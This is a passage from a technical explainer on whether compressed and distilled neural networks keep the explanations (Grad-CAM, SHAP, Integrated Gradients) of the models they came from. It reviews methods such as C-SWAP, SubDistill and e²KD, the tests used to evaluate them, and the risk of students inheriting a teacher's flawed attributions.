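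Developers can also bring a compressed model's explanations closer to the original's without computing any explanations during training. *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression* penalizes the squared difference between the two models' raw scores for all classes. A pruned network trained only on the true labels can make different mistakes from the original, and this penalty discourages that.

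A compressed model can be accurate and still disagree with the original on many images. In the paper's ImageNet experiment, a ResNet-50 pruned with an existing method that already included some distillation was 76.35% accurate but disagreed with the original on 4,491 test images. Matching the original's raw scores instead gave 76.13% accuracy and only 1,890 disagreements. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues more generally that a retained benchmark score should not be the default evidence of successful distillation.

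Matching raw scores generally also raised the overlap between the two models' attributions. The evidence is limited, because the paper reports this for only one small network, ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, and plots the overlap without giving averages.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' box experiment supports the finding. A student trained without a teacher had 50.0% of its explanation inside the box. Learning from the teacher's outputs raised this to 60.1%, and adding the explanations raised it to 71.1%, so output matching alone gave about half of the total gain. However, output matching can't guarantee similar explanations, as f and g show.

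### Explanations as a guide to compression

Some compression methods use explanations without trying to preserve them. ECQx (2021), a quantization method, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to estimate how much each weight matters, then uses that estimate to help assign the weight one of a few allowed values, including zero. The method is designed to make the network smaller while keeping it accurate, and the network's heat maps may still change.

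The same is true of a more recent pruning method. In 2025, Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, in *C-SWAP*, estimated each neuron's causal effect by removing it and averaging the relative change in the output:

effect = average of (output without the neuron − output) / output.

If removing a neuron lowers an output from 0.8 to 0.6, the effect on that example is −0.25. C-SWAP keeps a neuron if removing it significantly harms at least one class. It removes neurons that are harmful or whose effect is too small to detect, then tests the next neuron in the network that remains. This order matters when two neurons do the same job. Each looks unnecessary while the other is present, but after C-SWAP removes one, the test shows that the network needs the other.

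Bauvin and colleagues combined accuracy at all levels of pruning, without retraining, into one score, where higher is better. On ResNet-50, C-SWAP scored 80.3, random removal 30.8, and removal in the order given by Integrated Gradients 22.4. An explanation method can therefore be a poor guide to which parts of a network can be removed. Bauvin and colleagues judged C-SWAP by task performance and did not measure whether its explanations survived.

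A pruning rule that protects gradients might reduce the need for a matching penalty, but Khalid and colleagues didn't separate the effect of such rules from the effect of training after pruning.

#### Teacher maps in the training images

Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025), in *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients*, added the teacher's explanations to the student's training images. They computed an Integrated Gradients map for every image in advance, which took about two hours for CIFAR-10. During training, they blended one image in ten with its map, weighting the two equally. The student had 543,000 parameters, about a quarter of the teacher's 2.2 million.

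The best of ten students reached 92.6%, compared with 91.5% for the best student without distillation. The averages, which are a fairer comparison, were 91.18% without distillation, 91.62% with ordinary distillation and 92.02% with both distillation and the maps. Adding the maps to distillation raised average accuracy by about 0.4 points. Without distillation, the maps produced no statistically significant gain.

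Hernandez and colleagues also conclude that the method maintains interpretability. Their evidence is that the students' attention maps, which show where a middle layer is active, were more concentrated than the teacher's. The training objective does not reward the student for producing the same Integrated Gradients maps as the teacher, and comparing those maps would test the conclusion directly.

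#### Selecting what the student should learn

Chormai, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Lightweight Domain Experts from Large ML Models by Identifying Relevant Subspaces*, address students that need only a few of the teacher's classes. A plant-disease app, for example, has no use for a large network's ability to tell dogs apart. Their method, SubDistill, looks for the directions in each layer's activity that most affect the teacher's margin between its first and second choice:

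Δ = log(probability of the top class / probability of the second class).

The student then learns to reproduce the teacher's activity along those directions only. The penalty at each layer is

average of ‖V(a_c − μ_c) − Uᵀ(a_o − μ_o)‖²,

where a_o and a_c are the teacher's and student's activations and μ_o and μ_c their averages. U selects the relevant directions, and V rotates the student's activity to line up with them. Because V can only rotate or mirror, it can't stretch a poor match into a good one, so the student has to learn the pattern itself.

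Chormai and colleagues report that their method gives higher accuracy than existing layer-by-layer methods on parts of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and pixel-level heat maps closer to the teacher's. Training did not target these heat maps, so their similarity is more informative than a match that training had directly rewarded.

The choice of explanation method also matters. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) fed a teacher model's attributions into the attention of a small student translation model and measured how closely the student's translations matched the teacher's. Attributions from attention weights and from a method called Value Zeroing raised the match by 20 to 30 points on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of text overlap. This shows that those attributions contain useful information about the teacher's output, but not that the student's own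 explanations match the teacher's.

### The map or the reasoning

A student trained to match its teacher's Grad-CAM maps should do well when a developer compares the two models' maps, because the comparison repeats the training objective. The student will also tend to get a localization score close to the teacher's, but neither result proves that the two models use the same evidence.

Each cell in the last layer of a deep network draws on a much larger area of the photo than the cell covers. A student could therefore respond strongly in the cell over a diseased spot because of the colour of the surrounding soil. Its Grad-CAM map would match the teacher's, but hiding the spot would hardly change its output.

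In *Learning Interpretation with Explainable Knowledge Distillation*, Alharbi, Vu and Thai (2021) train a separate small network to imitate the teacher's SHAP maps, simplified to about 19 patches per image. The student's classifier receives the imitated map along with ordinary image features. This design makes it easier to see how a map can differ from the student's reasoning, because the imitated map could be excellent even if the classifier gave it almost no weight.

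One check applies explanation methods that were not used in training. Park and colleagues ran this check on their smallest student with three methods that, like layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), pass scores back through the network. The last column gives the share of the lost localization AUC that stochastic matching recovered.

| Explanation method | Original | Ordinary distillation | With matching | Loss recovered |
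|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 88.79 | 78.74 | 88.06 | 93% |
| Excitation Backprop | 84.14 | 76.31 | 82.31 | 77% |
| LRP | 85.29 | 79.60 | 82.46 | 50% |
| RAP | 84.54 | 80.85 | 83.53 | 73% |

The student evidently learned more than how to produce a particular Grad-CAM map, but Grad-CAM gives the most favorable estimate of how much it learned. All four methods also use the layer that the penalty acted on. LIME or SHAP would be a more independent check because they use only the network's outputs.

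Park and colleagues also ran ROAR. They found that the matched student's maps did almost as well as the teacher's, and concluded that matching had preserved the decision process. ROAR can't support that conclusion, because it trains a new classifier and never tests the student. A student that copied the teacher's maps exactly would get the same ROAR score as the teacher, whatever it based its own predictions on.

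It would be better to run a deletion or insertion test on the student itself and compare it with a second student trained the same way but without the matching penalty. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) shows why this control is necessary. It scored attributions of vision transformers by how far they beat random maps on the insertion test. Further training of the full-size model, without pruning, raised this margin from 0.20 to 0.32. In pruned models, distillation added 0.05 at 70% sparsity and 0.03 at 90%. But insertion scores divided by the model's confidence fell, so higher confidence may account for some of the apparent gain.

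Swapping the backgrounds in the bird photos is a more direct test, because it changes the evidence and checks the student's answer without using an explanation. In this test, e²KD transferred some of the teacher's reliance on the bird to the student, but far from all of it.

### Copying the original's mistakes

Matching treats the original network's explanation as correct. If a pneumonia classifier relies on the metal token that identifies a hospital, and its map shows this, the penalty trains the compressed network to mark the token too. If the original's map is inaccurate, the compressed network learns to reproduce the error.

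Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' box experiment shows a student taking on its teacher's weakness. The teacher with 75.7% of its explanation inside the box had an IoU of only 21.3% with the box, perhaps because it marked small parts of each object. An ordinary student had an IoU of 31.6%. The e²KD student had an IoU of 24.8%, which is closer to the teacher's but worse as localization. The bird experiment doesn't test this risk, because the teacher had already learned to focus on the bird.

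Park and colleagues considered matching the maps to outlines drawn by people, but such outlines are rare because they take so much work. They used the original network's maps instead because these were closer to the outlines than the compressed networks' maps. A developer can check whether that holds for a particular network by testing the original's faithfulness and localization before training a student on its maps. If the original relies on the wrong features, the developer should correct it first, as the bird teacher's developers did.

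Park and colleagues also warn that preserved explanations can create a false sense of security. Their example is a health monitor that wrongly declares someone healthy and gives a convincing explanation.
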